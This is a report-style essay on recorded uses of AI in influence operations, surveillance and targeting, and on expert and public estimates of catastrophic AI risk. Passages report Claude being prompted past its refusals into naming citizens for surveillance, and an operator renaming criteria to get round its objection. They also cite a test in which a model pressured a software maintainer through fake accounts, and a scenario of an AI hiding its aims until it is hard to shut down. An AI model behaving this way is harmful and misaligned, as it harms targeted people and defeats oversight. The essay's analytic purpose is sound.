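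Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about hypothetical AI systems. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for moderately precise ones. They trusted AI more for gathering intelligence than for carrying out strikes. This makes some sense, but a commander who would never let AI fire a missile could still act on its mistaken account of what the enemy is doing. The survey measured attitudes, so it cannot show how often officers would check such an account.

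None of these experiments put officers in an escalating crisis with a conversational AI adviser. Participants in the aircraft task could verify the right answer by looking, but officers in a crisis cannot check in advance whether a threat will make an enemy back down. Better technology may not reduce over-reliance. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more errors of over-reliance when an automated system is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. Officers who are sceptical of an unreliable adviser may stop checking a good one, which would make them more likely to miss its rare mistakes.

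## Recorded uses of AI in elections, surveillance and war

Campaigns, police forces and armies already use AI, so some evidence of its effects comes from outside experiments and simulations. Records of these uses show fairly clearly that AI lets a few people do work that used to need a large staff. They seldom show whether that work changed an outcome, such as that of an election or a battle. The main exception is a study of facial recognition in China, which found that police bought more of it after local unrest and that it seems to have reduced later protests.

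### Who keeps the records

Most of what the public knows about covert political uses of AI comes from AI companies, which can see what their users type. They often see an operation while its organisers are planning it and writing its material, but they cannot see how audiences respond. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, acknowledges that the company can no longer follow an operation once it goes live. It also describes its cases as notable and novel, not typical, so their number does not show how common such operations are. No company can see how people use a rival's model or one they run on their own computers.

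The companies also have interests of their own. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of accounts, likely from China, that OpenAI banned. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), people behind one network used ChatGPT to write posts and automate their logins, and a probably fake account posted an AI-edited picture of a data centre. OpenAI needs data centres and benefits if opposition to them looks foreign. The accounts may well have been Chinese, but that would not show that they created much of the opposition.

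News coverage can make the evidence look broader than it is. For example, Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) repeats Anthropic's findings without independently confirming them. Governments could check such findings themselves, but *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that US federal agencies were cooperating less with states and technology companies before the 2026 midterms.

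### Influence operations

An influence operation is an attempt to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. Companies have reported them for several years. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes ten cases of misuse, including influence operations with possible links to Russia and Iran. Anthropic's 2026 report describes nine influence operations and rates most of them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (material confined to one community on one platform) to six.

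| Who ran it, according to Anthropic | What they used AI to produce | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Russian operator in the Central African Republic | Scripts, posts and staff contracts for a radio station | 4 |
| Three Iranian state-aligned bodies | Campaign plans, propaganda manuals and posts | 3 |
| One man or woman in rural Bangladesh | Invented news stories for livestreams | 3 |
| An operator linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Dossiers, UN testimony and material for about 300 fake influencer accounts | 3 |
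| A French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites | 2 |
| A Turkish technology company working in Malaysia | Voter targeting and software to run about 1,000 fake accounts | 2 |
| People linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group | Messages impersonating a real activist | 2 |
| One operator in Kenya | Batches of 50 posts that looked spontaneous | 1 |
| People working for Russian state media | Articles, captions and broadcast scripts | Not rated |

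Most of this material drew little or no genuine response. The French agency's network published in about 20 languages and used more than 250 fake accounts to comment on its stories, but few other people seem to have noticed. Material spread most widely when the people behind it already controlled an outlet, such as the FM radio station in the Central African Republic. This fits the experiments on persuasion, where the difficulty of getting people's attention limited a chatbot's effect more than its persuasiveness did.

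The scale measures how far material spreads, so even a high rating does not mean that an operation changed anyone's mind. A false story could spread widely among people who already believe it. The Bangladeshi operation scored three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, although Anthropic found no evidence of a wider audience.

The labour savings are easier to see. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts and used a program that requested headlines, stories and image descriptions in fixed batches, then queued videos for upload a month ahead. In the Central African Republic, the Russian operator also had Claude score the station's staff on political criteria and recommend whom to fire. When Claude pointed out the political weighting, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and carried on.

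Some operations targeted officials instead of voters. The operator linked to the Emirates profiled 18 members of the European Parliament, copied the identity of a real human rights organisation, and wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council as if they were independent witnesses. The texts did not mention the Emirates. Anthropic could not confirm that this material reached the people it was meant for. A successful operation of this kind could matter without reaching millions of people, and it would leave fewer public traces for researchers.

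Other companies' disclosures are broadly similar. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found that operators from Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia used AI for research, writing and translation. Google had not found that output in circulation and saw no breakthrough in the operators' capabilities. Google did find videos from a pro-Russian campaign that seemed to use AI to clone real journalists' voices. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) stresses that operators usually combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts.

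Refusals by the models help only a little, because a police force with a large staff and budget does not depend on one chatbot. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help a person associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The same person asked it to edit status reports on a much larger set of covert operations, which OpenAI took as a sign of a sustained effort by Chinese police to suppress dissent.

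In all of these cases, a person decided what to do. But in a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and then, on its own initiative, made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

### Romania's annulled election

On 6 December 2024, two days before the run-off, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the country's presidential election, citing undeclared funding and the opaque, illegal use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom most polls had put in single digits, had won the first round on 24 November with about 23% of the vote. His campaign had spread mainly through TikTok, and he declared that he had spent nothing on it.

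The intelligence documents that the Romanian president had declassified two days earlier contain little about AI-generated material. They describe about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the last two weeks of the campaign, and payments to influencers for promoting Georgescu. People could have organised all of this without generative AI. TikTok does use a much older form of AI, a machine-learning system that decides what each user sees, and coordinated accounts can exploit it by making a video look popular.

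It is also unclear who was responsible. The documents suggested that a state actor was involved and compared the methods with Russian ones, but did not prove that Russia ran the campaign. The Romanian investigative outlet Snoop later reported that the governing National Liberal Party had paid for an influencer campaign that ended up helping Georgescu. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many votes the TikTok activity gained him, and many Romanians had other reasons to vote against the established parties.

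The annulment had a much larger political effect than any that researchers have measured from AI propaganda. Voters had to choose again in May 2025, without Georgescu, whom the authorities had barred from standing. The court protected the election if the manipulation was decisive, but otherwise it discarded millions of valid votes because it overestimated the threat. Fear of AI manipulation can therefore damage an election even when the manipulation is weak, and a government could dishonestly use the same argument to cancel an unwelcome result.

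### The 2026 midterms

American campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the November 2026 midterm elections, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024 (Deck 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). About 90% of the advertisements came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party. Rogelberg reported in October, when the total stood at $137 million, that more than 70% of AI campaign videos did not disclose their use of AI (Rogelberg 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*).

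The ratio implies that campaigns spent only about $60,000 in 2024, so almost any serious use in 2026 would have produced a huge multiple, and the growth is less dramatic than it looks. Most of the money paid for showing the advertisements. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) had identified at least 164 of them by early September, an average of nearly $500,000 each. Campaigns would probably have spent much of that on conventional advertisements otherwise. The totals do not show whether the AI versions persuaded more people. They also do not show whether any were deceptive, since an obviously invented cartoon and a fake recording of an opponent can both count as AI-generated.

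On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in the first day, before X suspended the account that had posted it. The social network analysis company Graphika and other researchers connected it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group known for videos of fake whistleblowers.

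Chatbots then repeated the accusation. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, the monitoring company NewsGuard asked several AI tools about the claim almost a day after the video came out. Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini and AI Overview presented it as a real accusation, and AI Overview cited pages that did not mention it. The likely reason is a data void, a period when a false claim is online but no reliable source has yet refuted it. The group may not have been trying to influence the chatbots.

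Chatbots seem to do better when reliable sources have had time to respond. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), they debunked false narratives about three quarters of the time. But a campaign that releases a lie during early voting may need voters to believe it for only a day or two. The Talarico video had many views, though many viewers may have lived outside Texas, already made up their minds or recognised it as fake.

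Chatbots can also mislead voters without anybody trying to deceive them. An NPR report, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), describes a study that put real voters' questions to seven chatbots. In October, 13.9% of the answers about how, when and where to vote were wrong or out of date. *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of the NPR report, adds that 5.9% of answers contained errors that could have caused a voter to miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a necessary step.

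Error rates varied more by chatbot than by question. Claude's answers were wrong or out of date one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. Claude, for example, gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some safeguards may not have been active, but the nonprofit behind the study said it had found comparable results on the ordinary website.

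These error rates don't measure how many votes were lost. Someone given the wrong registration deadline may check it on an official website, or may already have registered. Random errors would also hurt all parties, though they would most hurt the party whose supporters relied most on chatbots. In a separate test, NPR got four of five chatbots to produce lists of candidates to vote for. Such recommendations could influence an election more systematically if a popular chatbot consistently favoured one party, whether or not its owner intended it.

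### Facial recognition in China

The best evidence that AI strengthens a government's control comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman tested whether officials buy facial recognition in response to unrest, and whether the technology then reduces protest. They used a database of news reports to identify 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020, and matched them by place and date with almost three million government contracts.

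One study found that police bought more facial recognition technology, along with the high-resolution cameras it needs, in the quarter after unrest in their area. This timing suggests that officials saw the technology as a tool of political control and were not just replacing old equipment.

It is harder to show that the purchases worked, because protests tend to die down anyway and places that buy cameras after unrest are more troubled to begin with. A simple comparison could therefore be wrong in either direction. More people protest on fine days, and officials do not control the weather, so the researchers checked whether fine weather led to fewer extra protests in places that had already bought a lot of facial recognition than elsewhere.

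Suppose, as an invented example, that fine weather raises the number of protests from four to ten in a city with few cameras, but only from four to seven in a city with many. The weather added three fewer protests in the second city, which suggests that the cameras prevented about three. The researchers found a difference in this direction, and it remained when they accounted for richer places being able to afford more technology.

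Cities that bought facial recognition might also have hired more police or censored the local press more strictly, and either could produce the same pattern. The data come from news reports, so they would miss a protest that nobody was allowed to cover. Even after years of such purchases, people in many Chinese cities demonstrated against Covid restrictions in November 2022, and the government abandoned most of those restrictions within weeks.

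Still, the result matters for Acemoglu and Robinson's argument that rulers concede when they fear revolt, because it suggests that surveillance can make revolt less of a threat. The study also found that companies with police contracts later developed more software for commercial customers and were more likely to export, so spending on repression helped to pay for further innovation.

### Surveillance with fewer analysts

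Surveillance has traditionally required people to read files and decide whom to watch, but language models can now do much of the reading. Anthropic reports that a Chinese operation that gathers intelligence on religious groups once had many teams of analysts, but is now a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Its targets included Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists and members of Falun Gong, and its templates had a field for anything officials could use as leverage against the person.

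Anthropic found smaller examples elsewhere. A consultant working for Mali's security authorities used Claude to design a system for intercepting communications on all the country's mobile networks. An Iranian unit used Claude to analyse hundreds of thousands of social media posts, then chose 39 opposition accounts to monitor. A Chinese operator who knew no Arabic used Claude to write to people in Syria in the local dialect, trying to recruit them as informants on Uyghur fighters.

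These are the clearest signs so far that a state can use AI to replace some of the people it once needed for repression. In East Germany, the Stasi had about 91,000 employees in 1989 and roughly twice as many informants, any of whom could have leaked a file or warned a neighbour. An office with a few staff and a language model has far fewer people who could do either.

The models' refusals were an unreliable safeguard. Claude refused to write a weekly report for a Chinese user on suppressing unrest, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for interception, interrogation or close monitoring. In another case, it complied over many sessions without objecting. Anthropic banned the accounts, but a government can switch to a model it controls.

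The extent of the harm is mostly unknown. Anthropic could see that officials had asked for reports on people, but not whether police then detained those people. Its attributions also vary in strength. It had only low confidence that the operator in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security. But the case of a company that built a system to profile Iranian social media users closely matched a 2023 investigation by the journalism network Forbidden Stories.

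### Targeting and intelligence in war

Military uses of AI are harder to verify because armies keep their methods secret. The most detailed account of AI in targeting comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham of +972 Magazine in 2024. They said that early in the Gaza war, a system called Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. A check of a sample had found the system right about 90% of the time, which would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

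At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers were right, human approval did little to correct the machine's mistakes. This seems inconsistent with the experiments in which Israeli personnel were wary of AI advice, but those participants were not under wartime pressure to produce more targets. Nobody outside the army can tell how many deaths resulted from Lavender's errors and how many from human decisions about acceptable civilian casualties.

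The American army has saved labour in a similar way. In 2024, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported that a targeting team of about 20 people, using the Maven Smart System, could match the output of a team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The estimate came from exercises and measured how fast the team worked, not whether it chose the right targets.

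In Ukraine, AI is more often built into the weapon itself. Russian jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, so some drones now steer themselves over the final stretch after a person has picked the target. The Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Soldiers still have to launch these drones and choose what to attack, so the drones are far from the robot army that a coup would require.

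### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that AI companies let it use their models for any lawful purpose. It already used Anthropic's Claude models on classified networks. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said it had no plans for either use, but that a supplier could not dictate how the military operated. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain, a label normally meant for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures.

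The company's refusal was in some ways like an officer's refusal to obey an order, which is one of the checks people fear AI will remove. But it was a weak check, because OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. OpenAI said its agreement contained similar limits, but the government had shown that it could punish a supplier for insisting on them.

It was harder to stop using the technology. The Wall Street Journal reported that, shortly after the president's order, American commanders used Claude for intelligence assessments and to help identify targets in strikes on Iran. If an army cannot quickly do without a company's AI, the company has some power over it. Whether this is reassuring depends on whether the government or the company is more likely to abuse power. Neither answers directly to voters for what the AI does in a classified operation.

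### Plans for autonomous forces and rules to limit them

The Pentagon is reorganising to use more autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop reported in December 2026 that an internal memo called for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would combine the military's separate drone programmes and start work by 1 October 2027. Forethought had suggested that slow procurement might delay the automation of armies, and a single command with a deadline could weaken that protection. It could also put more machines under fewer officers. Creating the command would not settle how much the machines decide for themselves.

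After 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva on 21 November 2026 agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat. Experts have two years to write a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

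Even a binding agreement might do little to prevent political uses of such weapons. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which applies to armed conflicts, including civil wars, but not to riots and other internal disturbances. A government that sent armed robots against demonstrators in its own country could argue that the convention did not apply.

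## How experts, forecasters and the public rate the risks

Researchers cannot tell from records of past uses of AI how likely it is to cause mass unemployment or help somebody seize a state, so they also ask people to estimate the chances. Specialists in AI risk think that most of the dangers they study, including unemployment and power concentration, have at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. Trained forecasters have given far lower figures for AI disasters. Much of the gap comes from differences in what each study counted as a disaster, but the two groups also disagree when they answer the same question.

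### The Delphi study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 specialists from 37 countries assessed 24 risks for the five years to late 2030. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, participants give their judgements anonymously and see one another's answers and reasons between rounds, so they can change their minds without deferring to whoever is most senior.

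For each risk within their own expertise, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Giving 15 points to the top level meant estimating a 15% chance of catastrophe. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations take no further AI-specific measures. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers kept that description brief, so experts may have pictured different efforts, ranging from a few extra audits to strict new laws.

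Under business as usual, the average estimated chance of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, it stayed above 10% for five risks and was at least 5% for all 24.

| Risk | Experts in the subject | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Share of the risk remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% | 56% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21% | 12% | 57% |
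| Power centralization | 80 | 18% | 11% | 61% |
| AI misalignment | 125 | About 17% | 9% | 53% |
| Environmental harm | 34 | 17% | 12% | 71% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 17% | 7% | 42% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 66 | 11% to 19% | 11% | At least 58% |

Misalignment here means AI systems acting against human goals or values, and competitive dynamics means companies or states racing to deploy unsafe systems. The 17% for environmental harm comes from PPC Land, a trade news site. The range for inequality and unemployment is inferred from the largest falls that Saeri and colleagues list, which are 8 to 10 percentage points, so a risk that ended at 11% probably started no higher than 19%.

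Of the risks with a known starting figure in the table, mitigation reduces environmental harm least and power centralization second least. One panellist explained that the companies developing AI are often also best placed to capture its benefits, and that technical fixes do little to reverse this. Saeri and colleagues likewise attribute much of the risk's persistence to market structure and feedback between commercial and political power. They warn that a risk with a high starting figure has more room to fall, so a big drop in percentage points does not prove that experts find it easier to reduce. The order of the risks is also uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap, with power centralization at 12% to 25% and weapons and cyberattacks at 15% to 27.5%.

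None of these categories quite matches mass unemployment or the capture of a state. "Inequality and unemployment" also includes worse jobs and a wider gap between rich and poor. "Power centralization" also includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and one panellist who commented on that category was thinking about large companies crowding out start-ups, at a cost of up to $10 billion. An AI-enabled coup could fall under power centralization, weapons or misalignment, depending on how it happened, so the 18% is not an estimate of the chance of a coup.

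Manipulating voters belongs to another category, "disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale". Experts gave that category between a 5% and 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm with mitigations.

### What counted as catastrophic

The top level of the scale included more than a million deaths, financial losses of $100 billion or more, and "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". When a risk could cause several kinds of harm, MIT FutureTech, which ran the study, told experts to rate it by the most severe one. A financial loss of $100 billion could therefore count as a catastrophe on its own.

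That makes the threshold easy to reach through job losses. If two million people each lose $50,000 in pay in a year, the total is $100 billion. Two million is a little over 1% of the American labour force, so a year-long rise in unemployment of just over one percentage point could score the same as a pandemic that killed a million people. One panellist made a similar calculation with a million software engineers on $100,000 each, and objected that such losses could happen on the way to a flourishing future.

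The threshold may be even lower, because it is unclear from the scale whether the loss must come from a single event. Several panellists referred to a catastrophic level of $20 billion a year, perhaps because that adds up to $100 billion over five years. The threshold would then be met if 400,000 people each lost $50,000 a year. Some of these panellists thought that fraud and cyberattacks had already passed the threshold, so their answers describe current losses as much as a future disaster.

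The scale equates a million deaths with $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. American regulators typically value preventing one death at more than $13 million when deciding whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that rate, a million deaths would equal a loss of about $13 trillion, 130 times the study's financial threshold.

The scale has the opposite problem for political harms. It rates an authoritarian takeover as "severe", one level below catastrophic, unless democracy collapses globally. A coup in a single country that killed few people and did little economic damage might therefore miss the top level, while a modest rise in unemployment reached it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The scale also does not separately measure whether a harm is permanent, which is central to comparing unemployment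 and power concentration with extinction.

The study also did not settle whether experts should count all the damage that AI does or only the damage beyond what would have happened without it, a question raised by a panellist rating a different risk. The choice matters a great deal for jobs. If AI eliminates two million jobs and creates two million others that pay as well, the gross loss could pass the threshold even though total pay has not changed.

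### Who was on the panel

The researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them completed the survey. The other participants came from a public self-nomination form and professional networks. One way to qualify was to have worked in the field for two years. People who think AI risk is overblown have less reason to do that work or to volunteer for such a survey. Only 9 participants worked for leading AI companies, and 79% of the sample came from Europe or North America.

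Experts also rated only the subjects they knew, which may have added to the bias. The 80 who assessed power centralization may have taken up the subject because it worried them. The panel's top concerns provide a partial check, because all 272 experts could choose up to three risks from the full list. Power centralization came second, chosen by 23.5% of experts, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. If everyone had picked three risks at random, each would have received about 12.5%. So the worry about power centralization extends well beyond its specialists, though the panel included only people who work on AI risk.

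An average can also hide wide disagreement. Suppose nine experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 2% and a tenth puts it at 90%. The average is 10.8%, but the median, the middle answer, is 2%. Saeri and colleagues reported averages and found that experts differed sharply over the probability of catastrophic outcomes. The experts disagreed more about risks such as power centralization and misalignment, which have no historical record on which to base an estimate, than about risks such as cybercrime.

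The figures are better evidence that specialists take these risks seriously than of how often the harms will occur. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, told Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that the team was saying experts thought these risks deserved attention now, not that they would definitely happen.

### Forecasting tournaments

The best-known tournament on such questions is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. It included 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting political and economic events over a year or two. Both groups made forecasts, exchanged arguments in teams and revised their answers.

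The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, within five years. The Delphi study's threshold was one million deaths. The table shows each group's median forecast.

| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.1% | 12% |
| Human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

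The experts' 0.35% is about one sixtieth of the 21.5% that the Delphi panel gave to dangerous capabilities, although both figures cover the period to 2030. One reason for the gap is the size of the death toll that the tournament required. Another is that the tournament counted only deaths, so it would exclude any level of unemployment that didn't lead to mass death, as well as a bloodless coup that ended democracy everywhere. The low forecasts are therefore not evidence that unemployment or power concentration is unlikely.

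Saeri and colleagues also cite a question on the forecasting website Metaculus about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. They say their results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. This is a loose test, since forecasts of 3% and 20% would count as agreeing. But the agreement suggests that trained and amateur forecasters might also give substantial probabilities if the threshold for harm were low enough.

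### Why experts and forecasters disagree

The experts' estimate for a catastrophe by 2030 was 35 times the superforecasters'. Both groups answered the same questions, so differing definitions cannot explain the gap between the table's two columns.

Experts probably rate the risks higher than superforecasters partly because people who think AI could be disastrous are more likely to study it. The two groups also tend to reason differently. Superforecasters usually start with how often similar things have happened, and no technology has ever killed a tenth of humanity within five years. This approach can miss something new. Experts more often reason from a mechanism, such as an AI system that gains control of weapons, which can make a disaster seem likely because each step is plausible. If a disaster requires five steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole sequence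 has only a 33% chance.

More discussion does not seem to close the gap. In a later project by the same institute, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks examining each other's arguments. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Their estimates for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI could transform the world and how long people would have to respond.

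Superforecasters' record gives some reason to trust their judgement, but less on AI than on other subjects. In the 2022 tournament, they gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

The superforecasters underestimated how well AI would do mathematics, but they could still be right about catastrophe if institutions contain the danger. Part of their confidence about 2030 may have come from expecting slow progress, though, and they were wrong about that. Their forecasts from 2022 are a poor guide to what they would say now.

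### AI researchers, economists and business leaders

In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, a broader group than specialists in AI risk. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5%. When other respondents were asked about the same outcome caused specifically by an inability to control AI, the median was 10%. The second outcome is included in the first and so cannot be more likely, which means that a change of wording was enough to double the median.

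In the same survey, 79% of respondents thought that large-scale manipulation of public opinion deserved substantial or extreme concern over the following thirty years. The share was 73% for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations and 71% for AI making economic inequality worse. A person can be extremely concerned both about a likely harm and about an unlikely one that would be far worse, so these answers do not show that researchers considered the political risks more important than extinction.

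Researchers' forecasts for jobs also depended on whether the question was about tasks or occupations. In 2023, they gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automatable only by 2116. The two dates should be fairly close, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. A year earlier, the dates had been 2060 and 2164. The forecasts moved by 13 and 48 years in a single year, so the 2023 dates were never a firm basis for planning, and AI has improved a great deal since.

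Economists have mostly expressed their views in statements and personal forecasts. In 2017 the University of Chicago asked a panel of leading economists whether robots and AI were likely to increase long-term unemployment substantially in rich countries if training and labour-market institutions stayed the same. Fewer than half agreed. The economists' statement of July 2026 suggests that prominent economists now take the possibility more seriously, but it gives no probability, and its signatures don't show how many economists disagreed. Individual forecasts, such as Barnett's forecast about subsistence wages, are more precise, but each is only one person's judgement.

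The World Economic Forum asks a wider group of experts and leaders to rank global risks by their expected impact. In its 2025–2026 survey, respondents ranked misinformation and disinformation fourth over a ten-year period, adverse outcomes of AI fifth and inequality seventh. The top three risks were extreme weather, biodiversity loss and critical changes to the Earth's natural systems. Because the ranking is by severity, it does not show which outcomes respondents thought most likely.

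Large companies say much less about these risks in public. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched the public documents of the world's 100 largest listed companies. Of these, 41 acknowledged discrimination by AI, 35 acknowledged AI-enabled weapons or cyberattacks, and 3 acknowledged inequality or unemployment. None acknowledged power centralization. Companies use their reports mainly to tell investors what could hurt the company, so their silence does not mean that their managers consider a risk unlikely. A firm that expects to gain from automation or market power also has little reason to describe either as a danger. The sample excluded developers that were not publicly traded.

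### Public opinion

The American public is more pessimistic about jobs than many AI experts are. In 2024 surveys by the Pew Research Center, 64% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of experts. The experts had presented at AI conferences, and many of them build or apply the technology, so they might be more optimistic than risk specialists. Few people in either group expected AI to have a positive effect on elections (9% of the public and 11% of the experts).

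A Reuters/Ipsos poll in August 2025 asked about jobs, politics and war together:

| Question | Share of American adults |
|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will put too many people out of work permanently | 71% |
| Concerned that people could use AI to stir up political chaos | 77% |
| Think the government should never use AI to choose targets for military strikes | 48% |
| Think the government should sometimes use AI for that purpose | 24% |

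Fewer people worry about extinction. YouGov found in June 2025 that 43% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race, up from 37% in March. These polls all predate 2026, so they are a baseline for later surveys rather than a measure of current opinion.

The gap between 71% and 43% does not show how much more likely people think mass unemployment is, or which risk they would want a government to address first. A person may worry about extinction because it seems likely, or because even a small chance seems too high. People asked about each risk separately can also express concern about all of them without ranking them. To find out which risks people consider more likely or more urgent, a pollster would have to ask for probabilities, or make respondents divide a limited budget among the risks.

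The public has no special knowledge of how likely a coup or a collapse in wages is, but public opinion can affect what happens. Widespread worry about permanent job losses makes the early political conflict that Jedlička predicts more plausible, and could also create support for government action. Polls can show whether that support exists and is growing, but voters who say they are worried about AI may still choose candidates based on other issues, such as food prices.

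## How the two risks compare with human extinction and permanent loss of control

Mass unemployment and political manipulation would usually do less harm than extinction, because people would survive and could repair the damage. The main exception is an irreversible seizure of power, which would count as an existential catastrophe under the usual definitions. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how often ordinary social harm would become permanent, and how much weight to give people not yet born.

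### Severity, warning time and reversibility

| Outcome | Severity | Likely warning | Ways to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass unemployment | Many people lose income and status, but few die if governments replace the income | Months or years, from data on hiring and wages | New jobs, benefits, taxes on the owners of machines |
| Manipulated election | A worse government, perhaps for one term | Days or weeks | Courts, the next election |
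| AI-enabled coup | Loss of freedom, possibly mass killing | Possibly none | Revolt, defections, foreign pressure, the ruler's death |
| Permanent loss of control to AI | Anything from comfortable powerlessness to extinction | Decades if it is gradual, possibly none if the AI hides its aims | None, by definition |
| Human extinction | Everyone dies and nobody is born afterwards | Depends on the cause | None |

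Unemployment probably gives the most usable warning of these risks, because statisticians measure it every month and governments already know how to pay benefits. Loss of control might give no warning. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes an AI system that behaves well in every safety test and pursues its own goals only once it is too widely used to shut down easily.

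The worst political outcomes overlap with loss of control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction from an irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, in which people may stay numerous and prosperous but can never regain real influence over their future. Either a dictator with an unbeatable machine army or an AI system that took power for itself could leave everyone else permanently disempowered.

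### The case that social harms are likelier but lesser

Extinction requires many more things to go wrong than mass unemployment does. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that to cause extinction, a disaster would have to kill people who are scattered across the world, depend on infrastructure to different degrees, and could adapt after their governments and industries had failed. A financial collapse or regional war would not do that, and even a catastrophe that killed billions might leave survivors who could rebuild.

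Societies have also recovered from both kinds of harm. American unemployment reached about 25% in 1933 and had fallen below 2% by 1944. West Germany and Japan became stable democracies soon after 1945.

However, these recoveries happened when governments needed large numbers of people. The Second World War ended American unemployment because the government wanted millions of soldiers and factory workers, and defeating the dictatorships took armies of millions. History is therefore good evidence that people could recover from the harm today's AI might do, but weaker evidence about advanced AI, which could remove the need for workers and soldiers that made those recoveries possible.

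### Whether smaller harms can accumulate into a catastrophe

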